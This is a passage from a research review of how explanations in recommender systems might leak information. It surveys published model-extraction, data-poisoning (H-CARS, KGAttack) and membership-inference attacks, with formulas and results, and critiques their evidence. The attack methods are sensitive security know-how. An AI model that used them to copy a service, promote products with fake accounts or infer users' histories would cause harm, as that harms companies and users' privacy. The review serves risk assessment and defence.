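The usual baseline is an empty history. If the user has never watched film i, then x_i and z_i are both 0, and the film's attribution is 0 whatever its weight. An attacker therefore gets at most one number per past item, and histories are short. They average 95 of 3,381 films in the filtered MovieLens data, and between five and six of 1,374 items in one set of Amazon fashion purchases.

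Barkan and colleagues consider the empty baseline a poor choice because modern recommenders also learn from the items a user hasn't interacted with. Their method, SPINRec, samples baselines from real users' histories, computes an attribution map for each and keeps the map that best predicts the effect of removing items from the history. Suppose the baseline user in the invented example has watched B and D, and T's weight with D is 0.2. The formula gives 0.6 for A, 0 for B, 0.1 for C and −0.2 for D. The full map would then reveal a weight for a film the recipient has never watched and show that the baseline user watched it. A service that displays only the few most important past items would avoid both disclosures.

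The small steps along the path are also an obstacle for an outsider, because they pass through histories in which the user has 30% watched a film, and nobody can create such an account. Milli and colleagues' line search on neural networks would have the same problem.

### The boundary is another item's score

A classifier's boundary stays fixed while an attacker changes the input, but the score an item needs to enter a top-k list can move. The item must outscore the k-th best of its rivals, and the rivals' scores depend on the same history. In the worked example, removing B lowers T's score to 0.7, below U's original 0.8. But U's score drops by more, to 0.4, so T stays first.

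Using EASE on book, restaurant and film data, Černý and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a history that would push an item's score down to the original score of the k-th item. About 30% of the resulting explanations left the item in the top k. When they required the item to actually leave the list, an exact solver found an answer in every case, as long as they didn't also require the altered history to look realistic. Those answers changed between one and two past items on average in the Amazon and Yelp data. A linear recommender can therefore have short and correct counterfactuals, but finding them is slow (the median time over all their experiments was 11 seconds).

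Histories also change by whole items. DualCF relies on the midpoint between two counterfactuals, but no history lies halfway between {A, B, C} and {B, C}. T scores 0.2 higher than U with A in the history and 0.3 lower without it, but the attacker sees only that the order changed. A membership attack based on the distance to a counterfactual would likewise have to count removed items, which is a coarse measure when the sets are small.

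The explanation closest to a single inequality is one of why item T ranks above item C. Varasteh and colleagues trained a program to find items in a user's history whose removal would reverse the order of such a pair. In their example, *Alien* ranks above *Braveheart*, and removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* reverses the order. Most explanations were longer, and on MovieLens their best method had to remove more than 20 films on average. It reversed between 77% and 92% of pairs, depending on the data and the recommender. Some of the failures may be pairs that no removal can reverse. For example, a recommender for a general American audience is unlikely to rank Abbas Kiarostami's *A Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie* for anyone.

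Long answers are less useful to an attacker. If an answer removes 24 films from an average MovieLens user's history, about 70 remain. The resulting inequality compares two sums of about 70 weights each, so the attacker learns very little about any single weight.

A recommender also has a separate explanation for each user and recommended item, and each explanation concerns that item's weights. In Varasteh and colleagues' experiments, the top-10 lists from matrix factorization on MovieLens covered only 13% of the catalogue. Explanations of those lists would never give the weights of the other 87%, although an attacker might get some of those items recommended by using unusual fake histories. Without the scores, an attacker also can't tell whether a recommended item scored slightly or much higher than the alternatives.

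Companies retrain both classifiers and recommenders, but a recommender's training data changes whenever someone clicks. Two inequalities that an attacker collects a week apart may describe different weights and may even be inconsistent with each other.

### Counterfactuals for an item and for a list

Let P be the user's set of past items and R_k(P) the top-k list that the recommender computes from it. The counterfactual explanation for a recommended item t, following Chen and colleagues, is

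the smallest set E ⊆ P such that t is not in R_k(P \ E)

where P \ E is the history without the items in E. Several sets may tie for smallest. If the smallest set has two items, the attacker also learns that removing any single item would have left t on the list.

*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds a list-level counterfactual, a single set E whose removal pushes every item in R_k(P) off the list. A top-5 list has five item-level counterfactuals but one list-level counterfactual. When k = 1, as in the worked example, the two definitions are the same.

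Removing an item can mean deleting it from the history that the recommender reads, or deleting the interaction from the training data and retraining. Nguyen and colleagues do the first and keep the model's parameters fixed, so the result describes the model in use, which is what someone copying it needs. Retraining can change the weights for everybody, so an inequality obtained that way holds for a model that the service has never deployed.

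### How ACCENT finds the set

Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, developed ACCENT for removal from the training data. Retraining the model for every possible set would take far too long, so ACCENT estimates the result with influence functions, the same tool that Koh and Liang used to find influential training records for classifiers. For one interaction z among n training points, the estimated change in the parameters is

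θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the model's error on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. To keep the calculation manageable, ACCENT assumes that removing an interaction affects only the parameter vectors of the user and the items involved.

ACCENT then estimates how much removing z would shrink the lead of the recommended item t over a possible replacement r. It sorts the user's past items by this amount, from largest to smallest, and removes them one by one until their combined effect exceeds the lead. It repeats the search for every other item in the original top-k list and returns the smallest set of removed items it finds, together with the corresponding replacement.

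In the worked example, with the weights held fixed, T leads U by 0.2. Removing A shrinks the lead by 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1), while removing B or C widens it by 0.1 or 0.2 respectively. ACCENT would choose A and stop there, because 0.5 exceeds the lead of 0.2. The lead matters because a past item can support T and its rival equally, and removing such an item leaves the lead unchanged. Tran and colleagues compared ACCENT with a version that ranks past items by their effect on the recommended item's score alone. On a neural recommender called NCF, that version needed about eight items per explanation, and ACCENT needed fewer than five.

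They then retrained the models without the chosen items for 452 MovieLens users. The predicted replacement became the top recommendation in about 57% of cases with NCF and 82% with RCF, a recommender that also uses relations between items. The estimates of a set's influence were poor for NCF, with a typical error of 0.36, slightly more than the standard deviation of the true values (0.34). ACCENT also sometimes overestimates the combined effect of several removals and stops too early. Tran and colleagues suggest retraining to check each answer and removing more items if it fails, but that brings back much of the computation that ACCENT was meant to avoid.

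Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*, ran a similar test with 100 users per dataset. ACCENT succeeded in 53–54% of cases on MovieLens but only 27–29% on Yelp restaurant reviews. They also varied the size of NCF's vectors and found that explanations generally got worse as the recommender's error fell. They suggest that a badly trained model's recommendations have low confidence and are therefore easy to overturn. That part of the study covers one dataset and six model sizes, so it is only weak evidence that better recommenders are harder to explain.

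### How reliable are counterfactual explainers?

Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eleven explainers, six recommenders and three datasets. They generated explanations for 500 users and checked whether removing the past items in each explanation pushed the recommended item out of the top 3 or top 5. The table shows their top-5 results for matrix factorization. PRINCE is an older method based on random walks through a graph. LXR trains a separate network to score each past item's importance, and its explanations here included every item that scored above 0.5.

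| Dataset | PRINCE | ACCENT | LXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon fashion | 26% displaced, 0.5 items removed | 19%, 0.5 items | 70%, 1.9 items |
| MovieLens 1M | 11%, 9.0 items | 15%, 1.0 item | 76%, 10.8 items |
| Yahoo music | 19%, 4.5 items | 23%, 0.9 items | 65%, 2.5 items |

ACCENT's benchmark results are far below the 57% and 82% in the original paper, but the two tests define success differently. ACCENT stops once another item overtakes the recommended one, which may only drop from first place to second. The benchmark counts that as a failure. The averages and standard deviations that Nguyen and colleagues report also match a version of ACCENT that removed either one item or none, whereas Tran and colleagues' version removed between three and five on average. The benchmark shows that removing a set of items chosen to change the top recommendation often won't take it off the list, but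 it's weak evidence that ACCENT fails at its original task.

LXR was the most reliable of the three, partly because it removed more items. When it searched MovieLens for one set of films to remove for a whole top-5 list, it displaced 75% of the items in those lists, and the sets averaged 19 films. LXR's advantage also depends on the recommender. On the Amazon data, it did well with matrix factorization and a variational autoencoder (a neural network that compresses a history and reconstructs it). With DiffRec, a model that repeatedly removes noise from the user's data, a simpler method called LIME-RS did much better than LXR.

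With graph recommenders, an explainer may also change other users' interactions. On MovieLens, C2Explainer displaced 93% of the top-5 items recommended by LightGCN, a graph model, but it changed about 221,000 interactions per explanation in a dataset of 575,128. UNR-Explainer changed about one interaction per explanation and displaced 13% of the items. Some graph explainers were also slow. CF² needed almost 16 minutes per item on the Yahoo data, while LXR, once trained, needed about 2 milliseconds on matrix factorization. A busy service would probably choose a faster explainer, even a less accurate one.

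The explanations users see are usually shorter than LXR's. Barkan and colleagues removed the four past items that each method rated most important for a user's top recommendation. With matrix factorization on MovieLens, even the best method left the recommendation in the top 5 in 91% of cases. On the Yahoo data, the best method left it there in 46% of cases. Removing the four past items most similar to the recommendation left it there in 59%. Similarity is the simplest basis for a "because you watched X" line, so some of those lines may name items that the recommendation didn't depend on.

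These scores also depend on how researchers measure reliability. In *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025) object to tests that remove a fixed percentage of a user's history at each step. Removing ten per cent takes nine or ten films from an average MovieLens history, far more than a typical explanation names, but only one from a history of ten films. They also criticize tests that average over the entire history, or that mix items supporting a recommendation with items counting against it.

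An unfaithful explanation is less useful to an attacker. If the service in the worked example wrongly returned {B}, the attacker would conclude that T scores less than U on a history of A and C. In fact T scores 0.7 and U scores 0.4, so a surrogate trained on that explanation would learn the wrong order. An attacker who controls the account can check the explanation by deleting the named item and looking at the new list, but this takes another query and perhaps a wait until the service retrains. An attacker who has only seen another person's explanation can't check it. Chen and colleagues' poisoning attack trains its surrogate on ACCENT's output, so some of its training examples were probably wrong in this way.

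## Can explanations help an attacker copy or manipulate a recommender?

Explanations help an attacker only if they reveal something the ranked lists don't, and the lists alone are enough to copy some recommenders fairly well. Only one published attack, Chen and colleagues' H-CARS, seems to have used recommender explanations. The explanations improved the attack's surrogate model in one experiment, but the study doesn't show how much they helped the attacker promote products.

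### What a list reveals

A top-k list hides the scores, but it shows that every item on it scored higher than every item left off. In theory, these comparisons can be enough to recover a whole model. In *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) study services that predict a value for each option from a user's features, then return only the best choice. They prove that if the predictions are linear and the set of possible choices meets a certain condition, any model that makes the same choice as the service on every input must be the service's model multiplied by a positive number.

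Intuitively, the condition means that items must compete for limited space. If a service could accept or reject each item separately, an attacker could learn from its choices only whether each item's value was positive or negative. Doubling all of one item's values would not change those choices, so the attacker could not detect it. When items compete, doubling one item's values can change which items are chosen, so the attacker can learn how the values compare. Items in a recommender compete in this way for its k places.

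The attacker looks for inputs where a small change would alter the recommender's choice. To find them, the attacker fits a model to the answers so far, submits inputs close to that model's boundaries, and refits it. In tests on synthetic data and a short-video recommendation task, this gave smaller errors than fitting a model without choosing queries this way. However, the proof doesn't cover an attacker with a fake account. It assumes that the attacker can submit any numbers as features and that there are more features than items, whereas a watch history is a row of ones and zeros with one entry per item.

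### Copying a recommender with invented histories

*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, by Yue, He and colleagues, tests what an attacker can learn from a sequential recommender's ranked lists. The attacker has no training data and doesn't know which items are popular, but can submit any history and get back the top 100 items in order. The attacker starts with one random item, adds an item from the returned list to the history and submits the longer history. The resulting history looks somewhat like a real person's, because the recommender has learned from real people which items tend to follow which.

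The attacker then trains a surrogate to put items in the same order. Let sᵢ be the surrogate's score for the item in place i of the target's list, and nᵢ its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue. The training penalty is

L = 1/(k − 1) × Σ max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + 1/k × Σ max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂)

The first sum grows when the surrogate doesn't score an item at least λ₁ above the next one on the list. The second grows when the surrogate scores a random item above a listed item or less than λ₂ below it.

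Yue and colleagues measured success by Agreement@10, the share of the target's top ten that also appears in the surrogate's top ten. They attacked a recurrent network, NARM, and two transformers, SASRec and BERT4Rec, on three datasets: MovieLens 1M, Steam game purchases and Amazon beauty products. With 5,000 invented histories and a surrogate of the same design as the target, agreement averaged 0.574, ranging from 0.291 for BERT4Rec on the beauty data to 0.747 for NARM on MovieLens. With histories made of random items, the average was 0.452.

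Yue and colleagues count each history once towards the budget of 5,000, although the attacker reads a new list after every item. With histories of up to 200 films, the MovieLens attack could involve about a million lists of 100 films each.

A surrogate can also recommend well without agreeing closely with its target. When the models had to find a user's real next item among 100 random ones, the surrogates ranked it in their top ten about 95% as often as the originals did. So a competitor who only wants a working recommender may not need explanations, but an attacker planning a further attack needs a surrogate that makes the same recommendations as the target.

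Yue and colleagues tested this by using the surrogate to choose items to add to users' histories, so that the real recommender would promote a particular product. Against NARM on MovieLens, the attack was 94.8% as effective as one that used the real model. This fell to 66.2% on the Steam data and 55.6% on the beauty data. The beauty data is the sparsest of the three, and surrogates built from recommendation lists alone were worst there. If explanations help an attacker, they probably do so in catalogues like that one, where most people have interacted with only a few items.

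### Better attacks on the same lists

Later researchers have improved the attack without using explanations. In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) let a language model choose the next item instead of picking at random. They give the model the beginning and end of its history so far, a summary of its supposed tastes, and the target's list in shuffled order. They shuffle the list because the model favours items near the top. When they showed it 100 unrelated products, 70% of its choices came from the first 30 places. They also mix in random histories so that the surrogate learns about items the target rarely recommends.

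With 5,000 histories and top-100 lists, LLM4MEA's Agreement@10 was between 0.51 and 0.81, depending on the recommender and the dataset. These are the averages over all nine combinations of three recommenders and three datasets:

| Source of the surrogate's training histories | Average Agreement@10 |
|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues' method, rerun | 0.56 |
| Random items | 0.63 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.70 |
| A limited sample of the target's real training data | 0.71 |

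Random histories did better than the language model against BERT4Rec on two of the three datasets. But on average, LLM4MEA came so close to real data that more realistic histories probably wouldn't help much. The attack is also cheap, as the language model cost about $8 to $38 for one target, depending on how many items it chose at a time.

In the table, random histories beat Yue and colleagues' method, although they lost to it in the original paper. The largest discrepancy is for BERT4Rec on the beauty data, where random histories gave an agreement of 0.04 in Yue and colleagues' experiments and 0.70 in Zhao and colleagues', with the same number of histories. A study measuring the effect of explanations would therefore have to run its own attack without explanations, because a baseline borrowed from another paper could easily create a false effect or hide a real one.

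Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, changed what the surrogate learns from each list. Their attack gives the item at position j a value of αʲ⁻¹, converts the values into probabilities, and trains the surrogate to match both the probabilities and the order. With α = 0.97, the best setting they found, the tenth item has 76% of the first item's value. The values come from an assumption about how people's attention fades as they read down a list, so they add no information about the target's scores.

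Agreement@10 was 0.63 to 0.76 on MovieLens, 0.72 to 0.78 on Steam and 0.36 to 0.47 on the beauty data. Some of the gains over the older method were small, such as from 0.747 to 0.757 for NARM on MovieLens. The largest was for BERT4Rec on Steam, from 0.607 to 0.721, but Yue and colleagues had themselves reported 0.667 for the older method. The paper follows earlier experimental settings and gives no query budget of its own.

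The "behavior-consistent" part of the attack is how it chooses items to add to someone's history. An attack that follows only the surrogate's gradients may add products that look out of place, such as a smart speaker in the history of someone shopping for running headphones. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore prefer items that people often view or buy together with the promoted product, which they identify from historical logs. An attacker without logs could get some of this information from a public explanation such as "customers who bought this also bought", but the researchers didn't test that.

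Several other attacks copy recommenders with little or no training data. *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) combines a small part of the target's data with other data about the same items. *Sim4Rec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to generate the invented histories. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends data-free copying with graph methods.

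Nobody seems to have compared two attackers who have the same histories and recommendation lists when only one also sees a reason for each recommendation. The result would probably depend on the length of the lists. When Zhao and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 200 items, longer lists produced better surrogates. Many services show far fewer than 100 items at once, and reasons might help an attacker more with a list of ten items than with a list of a hundred.

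### How H-CARS uses counterfactuals

H-CARS (Horn-Clause Attacks to Recommender Systems) is a poisoning attack that begins by building a surrogate model. The Horn clauses are rules of the form "if the user chose A and B and C, recommend T". Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can see part of the interaction matrix, request any user's top-k list, and get the counterfactual explanation for any user-item pair from an explanation service.

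The surrogate is a neural network that imitates logical reasoning. It represents each interaction by a vector and has small trained components that play the roles of "not", "and" and "or". In logic, the rule above is equivalent to

(not A) or (not B) or (not C) or T

The network combines the vectors accordingly and compares the result with a fixed vector that stands for "true". The closer the result is to that vector, the higher T's score. In ordinary training, the surrogate learns to score items a user chose above random items the user didn't choose.

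The counterfactuals add negative examples. In the earlier worked example, where the counterfactual explanation for T is {A}, the surrogate should learn that "A and B and C" leads to T but "B and C" doesn't. Chen and colleagues argue that this helps it to tell the items a recommendation depends on from items that merely tend to appear alongside it. They add a counterfactual loss to the training, which they print as

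L_cf = −Σ log sim(c⁺, c^CF)

Here c⁺ is the vector for the rule with the full history, c^CF is the vector for the rule without the removed items, and sim measures their similarity. According to the text, the loss should push the two vectors apart, but minimizing the printed formula would pull them together. The formula probably contains a misprint, so anyone reproducing the attack would have to guess the correct version.

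To design the fake users, H-CARS first calculates how the promoted item's vector would have to move for the surrogate to recommend the item to real users. It then searches for a fake history that would pull the vector in that direction when the recommender trains on it. The attack adds one fake user at a time and recalculates the direction before creating the next.

### What the experiments found

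Chen and colleagues tested H-CARS on MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films, and on Yelp data with 31,668 users and 38,048 businesses. They targeted NCF and RCF, using counterfactuals generated by ACCENT. In each case, the attacker tried to promote five items with fake users numbering 0.5% to 5% of the total. At 5%, the attacker would need about 47 fake accounts on MovieLens and nearly 1,600 on Yelp.

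Chen and colleagues measure success by the hit ratio at 10, the proportion of users who have at least one promoted item in their top ten. They report it multiplied by 100. The table shows their results with 5% fake users, for 80% and 30% of the training data.

| Data and target | H-CARS, 80% of data | Best rival, 80% | H-CARS, 30% of data | Best rival, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NCF | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
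| MovieLens, RCF | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Yelp, NCF | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Yelp, RCF | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

H-CARS came first in all of these comparisons, but often by a small margin, and it did not lead in some other tests with few fake users. With 80% of the data and only 0.5% fake users, an older method, DL-Attack, did slightly better in three of the four combinations of data and target. Across the study's 32 settings, H-CARS led in 27, tied for first in two and trailed in three.

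The results are hard to interpret because the unit is unclear. If 0.91 is a percentage, as labelled, then 0.91% of users saw a promoted film, which on MovieLens is between eight and nine people. The attacker would have needed 47 fake accounts to reach them, and the lead over the best rival would be equivalent to half a user. If the multiplication by 100 is a mistake, 0.91 means 91% of users, which would be an extremely damaging attack. The percentages quoted in the text don't consistently match the table on either reading. For example, the text gives the advantage over one rival with 30% of the data as 0.6%, but the table has 0.35 against 0.29, a difference of either 0.06 or 6 percentage points.

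The H-CARS paper also gives no error bars, and it doesn't report the promoted items' hit ratio before the attack. Without that ratio, we can't tell how much of a hit ratio of 0.06 or 0.20 the attack caused, because the recommender may have shown the items to a few users anyway. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), which describes an attack on recommenders built on language models, the promoted items reached some users even with no fake accounts.

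### How much did the explanations help?

The comparison with rival attacks can't show whether explanations help an attacker, because the attacks differ in design and Chen and colleagues gave the rivals the counterfactual explanations too, as negative examples.

The evidence about explanations comes from the test of the surrogate with and without counterfactuals, which used MovieLens and NCF. The surrogate with counterfactuals had the highest top-ten precision, ahead of both the surrogate without them and a standard matrix factorization model. Its advantage over the surrogate without counterfactuals grew as the training data increased.

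This is evidence of marginal leakage, but it has gaps. Chen and colleagues don't say whether "precision" means agreement with the target's lists or success at predicting what users actually chose. Yue and colleagues' experiments show that a surrogate can do well on one and poorly on the other. The test also evaluates only the surrogate. Nobody ran the complete poisoning attack without counterfactuals, so we don't know whether the better surrogate would have led to any additional product recommendations.

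The comparison also puts the attacker without explanations at a disadvantage. Judging by the formulas, the surrogate learns from observed interactions and counterfactuals but doesn't train on the target's ranked lists, even though the attacker can request them. A surrogate without counterfactuals therefore lacks the lists that LLM4MEA uses to reach an agreement of about 0.70. The attacker with explanations can also send the service many extra queries. A fairer test would let the other attacker use the same number of queries to request lists.

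H-CARS had a larger relative lead when data was scarce. On MovieLens with NCF, it beat the best rival by about 6% with 80% of the data and by 21% with 30%. The counterfactuals may not explain this, because they helped more in the surrogate test when there was more data. The larger lead may well come from the logical surrogate or from the way H-CARS designs its fake users.

### Could a real attacker get these explanations?

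The explanation service in the study reveals much more than Netflix's "because you watched" rows, which show the account's owner one past title for a whole row of recommendations. If a company explained any customer's recommendations to strangers, it would have a worse problem than poisoning, because each explanation would list things the customer had watched or bought.

A more realistic attacker would see only the explanations shown to their own fake accounts. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes KGAttack, an attack that assumes roughly this level of access but doesn't use explanations. It links items through public facts, such as a film's director, actors and genre. To promote the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, for example, it might create fake users who liked both that film and the first one. The attacker then checks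 the recommendations shown to a few "spy" accounts, and a learning program uses the results to improve the next fake user's history.

Explanations could make those spy accounts more informative. A spy account shows only whether the promoted film appeared. A line such as "because you watched X" might also show which past film was responsible, so the attacker could connect the promoted film to X in the next batch of fake histories. No published experiment has tested this guess, but one would need no special access and would test the danger better than H-CARS.

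By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a replication of H-CARS or a later attack that poisons recommenders through their explanations. Chen and colleagues presented H-CARS in a short conference paper in July 2023, and one co-author's university lists six citations for it. Nguyen and colleagues' reproducibility study covers ACCENT and other explainers, but not H-CARS.

Poisoning attacks that don't use explanations have become more efficient. *IndirectAD* (2025) promotes an item by tying it to a second "trigger" item that is easier to get recommended. It works with as few as 0.05% of users being fake, a tenth of the smallest share in the H-CARS experiments. An explanation-based attack would now have to outperform methods like this one, rather than those of 2023.

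### Attacks on the explanations themselves

An attacker might also change the explanations while leaving the recommendations roughly as they are. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra (2023), in *Stability of Explainable Recommendation*, imagine a phone maker that alters the battery and screen scores behind an explanation to make its phone appear to suit a particular shopper. Their experiment is simpler and measures how much adding noise to the recommender's parameters degrades the explanations.

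The experiments used three recommenders that explain a product by naming five of its features, such as the battery. An explanation's F1 score combines the share of its named features that the user had praised in a review of the product with the share of praised features that it named. The experiments added either random noise or adversarial noise, which changes the parameters in the direction that most increases the model's error. The table gives the F1 scores at the highest noise level tested.

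| Data and recommender | No noise | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon electronics, CER | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Amazon electronics, A2CF | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Amazon electronics, EFM | 0.090 | 0.028 | not tested |
| Yelp, CER | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Yelp, A2CF | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Yelp, EFM | 0.031 | 0.024 | not tested |

Adversarial noise did more damage than random noise in every test that included both. But the explanations were poor from the start, with no score above 0.09. A2CF on Yelp is the most worrying case. Its explanation score fell by about a quarter while its recommendation quality hardly changed (from 0.645 to 0.636 on a standard ranking measure), so a company that monitored only its recommendations might not notice the damage.

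The attacker in this experiment must be able to change the model's parameters, and anyone who can do that could change the recommendations directly. The noise made explanations less accurate in general but didn't steer them towards praising a chosen phone, so the scenario with the phone maker remains untested.

An outsider could more plausibly attack by supplying false training data. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that poisoned data can distort the counterfactuals of ordinary machine-learning models, so that people appear to need larger changes to get a better decision. They didn't study recommenders, but a recommender learns from the activity of its accounts, including fake accounts.

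When a site shows public lists of related items, a single attack can corrupt both a recommendation and its explanation. Yue and colleagues mention earlier work on poisoning recommenders that rely on which items people view together. If fake accounts repeatedly view a popular camera and an obscure lens, the lens may appear on the camera's page under "people also viewed".

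## What can an onlooker learn about the person who receives a recommendation?

An onlooker can learn a lot about someone's past behaviour from their recommendations. An item-based explanation makes this easier, because it names something the person has watched or bought. It is much harder to tell whether the recommender trained on that person's data. Several papers report near-perfect attacks using only ranked lists, but their tests mostly compared established users, who got personalised recommendations, with newcomers, who got the most popular items.

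### What membership means for a recommender

A membership attack on a recommender can target a user, a single interaction or a social tie, and success against one doesn't imply success against the others. A company may train on most of a customer's purchases but leave out last week's, or one that the customer asked it to delete. A customer may also buy the same item twice, and only one of the purchases may be in the training data. A definition of membership that treats each user and item as a single pair can't distinguish these two purchases, as He and colleagues note in their survey.

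Single interactions are the most revealing target, but they're hard to attack without the recommender's scores. *RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025) adapts a strong attack on classifiers to this problem. The attacker trains several recommenders, each on a random half of a dataset, and records the scores they give to interactions they didn't train on. If the real recommender gives an interaction a much higher score than expected from those scores, the attacker guesses that it trained on that interaction.

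The attack needs a score for a chosen user and item, which an onlooker with a top-k list doesn't have. He, Gu and Chen intend it mainly for companies that want to check their own models. They rate the risk to an interaction as ln(TPR/FPR), where TPR is how often the attack catches members and FPR is how often it wrongly flags non-members. If TPR is ten times FPR, the risk score is ln 10, or about 2.3.

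MINER, an earlier attack that the survey describes, can work from a ranked list. It measures the distance between the item in question and each recommended item, then divides each distance by log₂(rank + 1) to account for the order. However, a person's taste can produce the same pattern as membership in the training data. A horror fan's recommendations will resemble almost any horror film, whether or not the recommender trained on a record of the fan watching it. He et al. therefore call for experiments that compare a recommender's behaviour with and without the interaction in its training data.

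An attacker may also guess from two people's lists that they know each other, since friends often have similar tastes. The guess could be right even if the recommender never had a record of the friendship.

### Comparing a list with a history

Zhang and colleagues' attack on users relies on the idea that a recommender will recommend items close to a person's past choices if it has learned from them. The attacker needs the user's history as well as their recommendations. The attack has four steps:

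1. The attacker takes a set of ratings that covers the whole catalogue and uses matrix factorization to give each item a vector.
2. The attacker averages the vectors of the user's past items, averages the vectors of the recommended items, and subtracts the second average from the first.
3. The attacker trains a shadow recommender, a stand-in for the real one, on part of a similar dataset. The attacker knows who its members are, and calculates the same difference for its members and non-members.
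4. A small neural network learns from these examples which differences indicate a member, and the attacker applies it to the real user.

The table shows the attack's AUC. The main figure in each cell is for a shadow recommender of the same type as the target, and the range in brackets is for the two other types.

| Target | Amazon music | Last.fm | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 0.926 (0.513–0.843) | 0.939 (0.732–0.827) | 0.998 (0.931–0.976) |
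| Latent factor model | 0.775 (0.494–0.885) | 0.777 (0.796–0.809) | 0.871 (0.792–0.914) |
| NCF | 0.987 (0.554–0.750) | 0.916 (0.774–0.793) | 0.998 (0.670–0.706) |

The attack is strong when the attacker knows the target's algorithm and has similar data. If the shadow recommender uses a different algorithm, the attack can do no better than guessing, as happened on the Amazon data with an NCF shadow recommender and an item-based target. But when the target was the latent factor model, a form of matrix factorization, a different type of shadow recommender sometimes worked better than the same type, so an attacker who can't check the results would have trouble knowing which to use.

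For the item-based recommender on MovieLens, the AUC also fell with shorter lists, from 0.998 with 100 recommendations to 0.764 with 20. An onlooker glancing at someone's phone would probably see fewer than 20.

These results also depend on recommending only the most popular items to non-members. When Zhang and colleagues instead drew non-members' lists at random from a larger pool of popular items, the AUC for NCF on the Amazon data fell from 0.987 to 0.576. So in that case the attack seems to have worked largely by detecting the standard list given to non-members.

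### Using an empty account

If newcomers all get the same popular items, an attacker can see them by opening an account. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack based on this idea. It needs no shadow recommender and no knowledge of the target's algorithm, but it does need the user's history and recommendation list, and a set of ratings from which to calculate item vectors.

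The attacker averages the item vectors for the empty account's recommendations (p), the user's history (h) and the user's recommendations (r), then compares two distances:

guess "member" if ‖r − p‖ > ‖r − h‖

In other words, the user counts as a member if their recommendations are closer to their own history than to the popular items.

Chi and colleagues tested this attack on five recommenders, including three sequential models. Its accuracy ranged from 79% to 99% on MovieLens, from 62% to 92% on Amazon beauty products, and from 65% to 99% on purchases from a Taiwanese supermarket chain. The attack took about four seconds on average, while Zhang and colleagues' took more than two minutes. For one sequential model on MovieLens, accuracy stayed above 97.5% for every list length between 10 and 100.

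On the beauty and supermarket data, the attack never flagged a non-member as a member. This error was easy to avoid because the non-members were new users who received the popular items. If a non-member's list is identical to the empty account's, the distance between the two lists is zero and the attack can't flag that person. The attack did miss members, and it identified only 24% of them when the target was NCF on the beauty data.

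The test also provides little information about established users whose data the company left out of training. Suppose a customer opts out of training, but the service still uses their recent purchases to choose recommendations. Those recommendations will probably resemble the purchases, and the attack will classify the customer as a member. The attack detects personalization, which can happen without training on the person's data.

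### When newcomers get personal recommendations too

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Reference Recommendation Based Membership Inference Attack Against Hybrid-Based Recommender Systems* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar criticism of earlier experiments. A real user with a history can be a non-member, for example because they opted out of data collection. The paper also studies hybrid recommenders, which use attributes such as age, gender, occupation and postcode as well as past interactions. A hybrid recommender can give newcomers personalised recommendations, so an empty account no longer shows what every non-member would get.

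Their attack asks the recommender for two lists for the same person. One uses the person's history and attributes, and the other uses only the attributes. With r as the average vector of the full list, h as that of the history and a as that of the attributes-only list, the attacker calculates

ρ = ‖r − h‖ / ‖r − a‖

and guesses "member" if ρ is below 1. The tests used two hybrid recommenders, DropoutNet and Heater, on two sizes of MovieLens data.

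| Recommender and data | Correct guesses, threshold of 1 | Members caught when 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DropoutNet, MovieLens 1M | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| DropoutNet, MovieLens 100K | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Heater, MovieLens 1M | 83.8% | 97.8% |
| Heater, MovieLens 100K | 75.2% | 56.1% |

Two older attacks, including Zhang and colleagues', guessed correctly close to 50% of the time on most of these tests. The last column suggests that 1 isn't the best threshold on the larger dataset. Another threshold catches nearly all the members there with few false alarms, but an attacker would need to know some members and non-members to find that threshold.

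Someone who can only see a person's screen couldn't run this attack, because it also requires an attributes-only list for that person. The onlooker could perhaps approximate one by opening an account with the same age, gender, occupation and postcode, but the experiments didn't test this.

It's also unclear how well the attack distinguishes training on a person's history from other uses of it. Chi and colleagues argue that a non-member's full list will be close to the attributes-only list. This makes sense if the recommender can't use the history of someone it didn't train on. But if it takes everyone's latest history as input, an established non-member's list may also move towards that history, and the attack would have the same problem as the empty-account test.

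### Recovering past clicks

An onlooker may want to know what someone has been reading or buying, not what is in the training data, and may not have the history that the attacks above require. Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, tested whether an attacker could recover a user's past clicks from the items a service later showed them.

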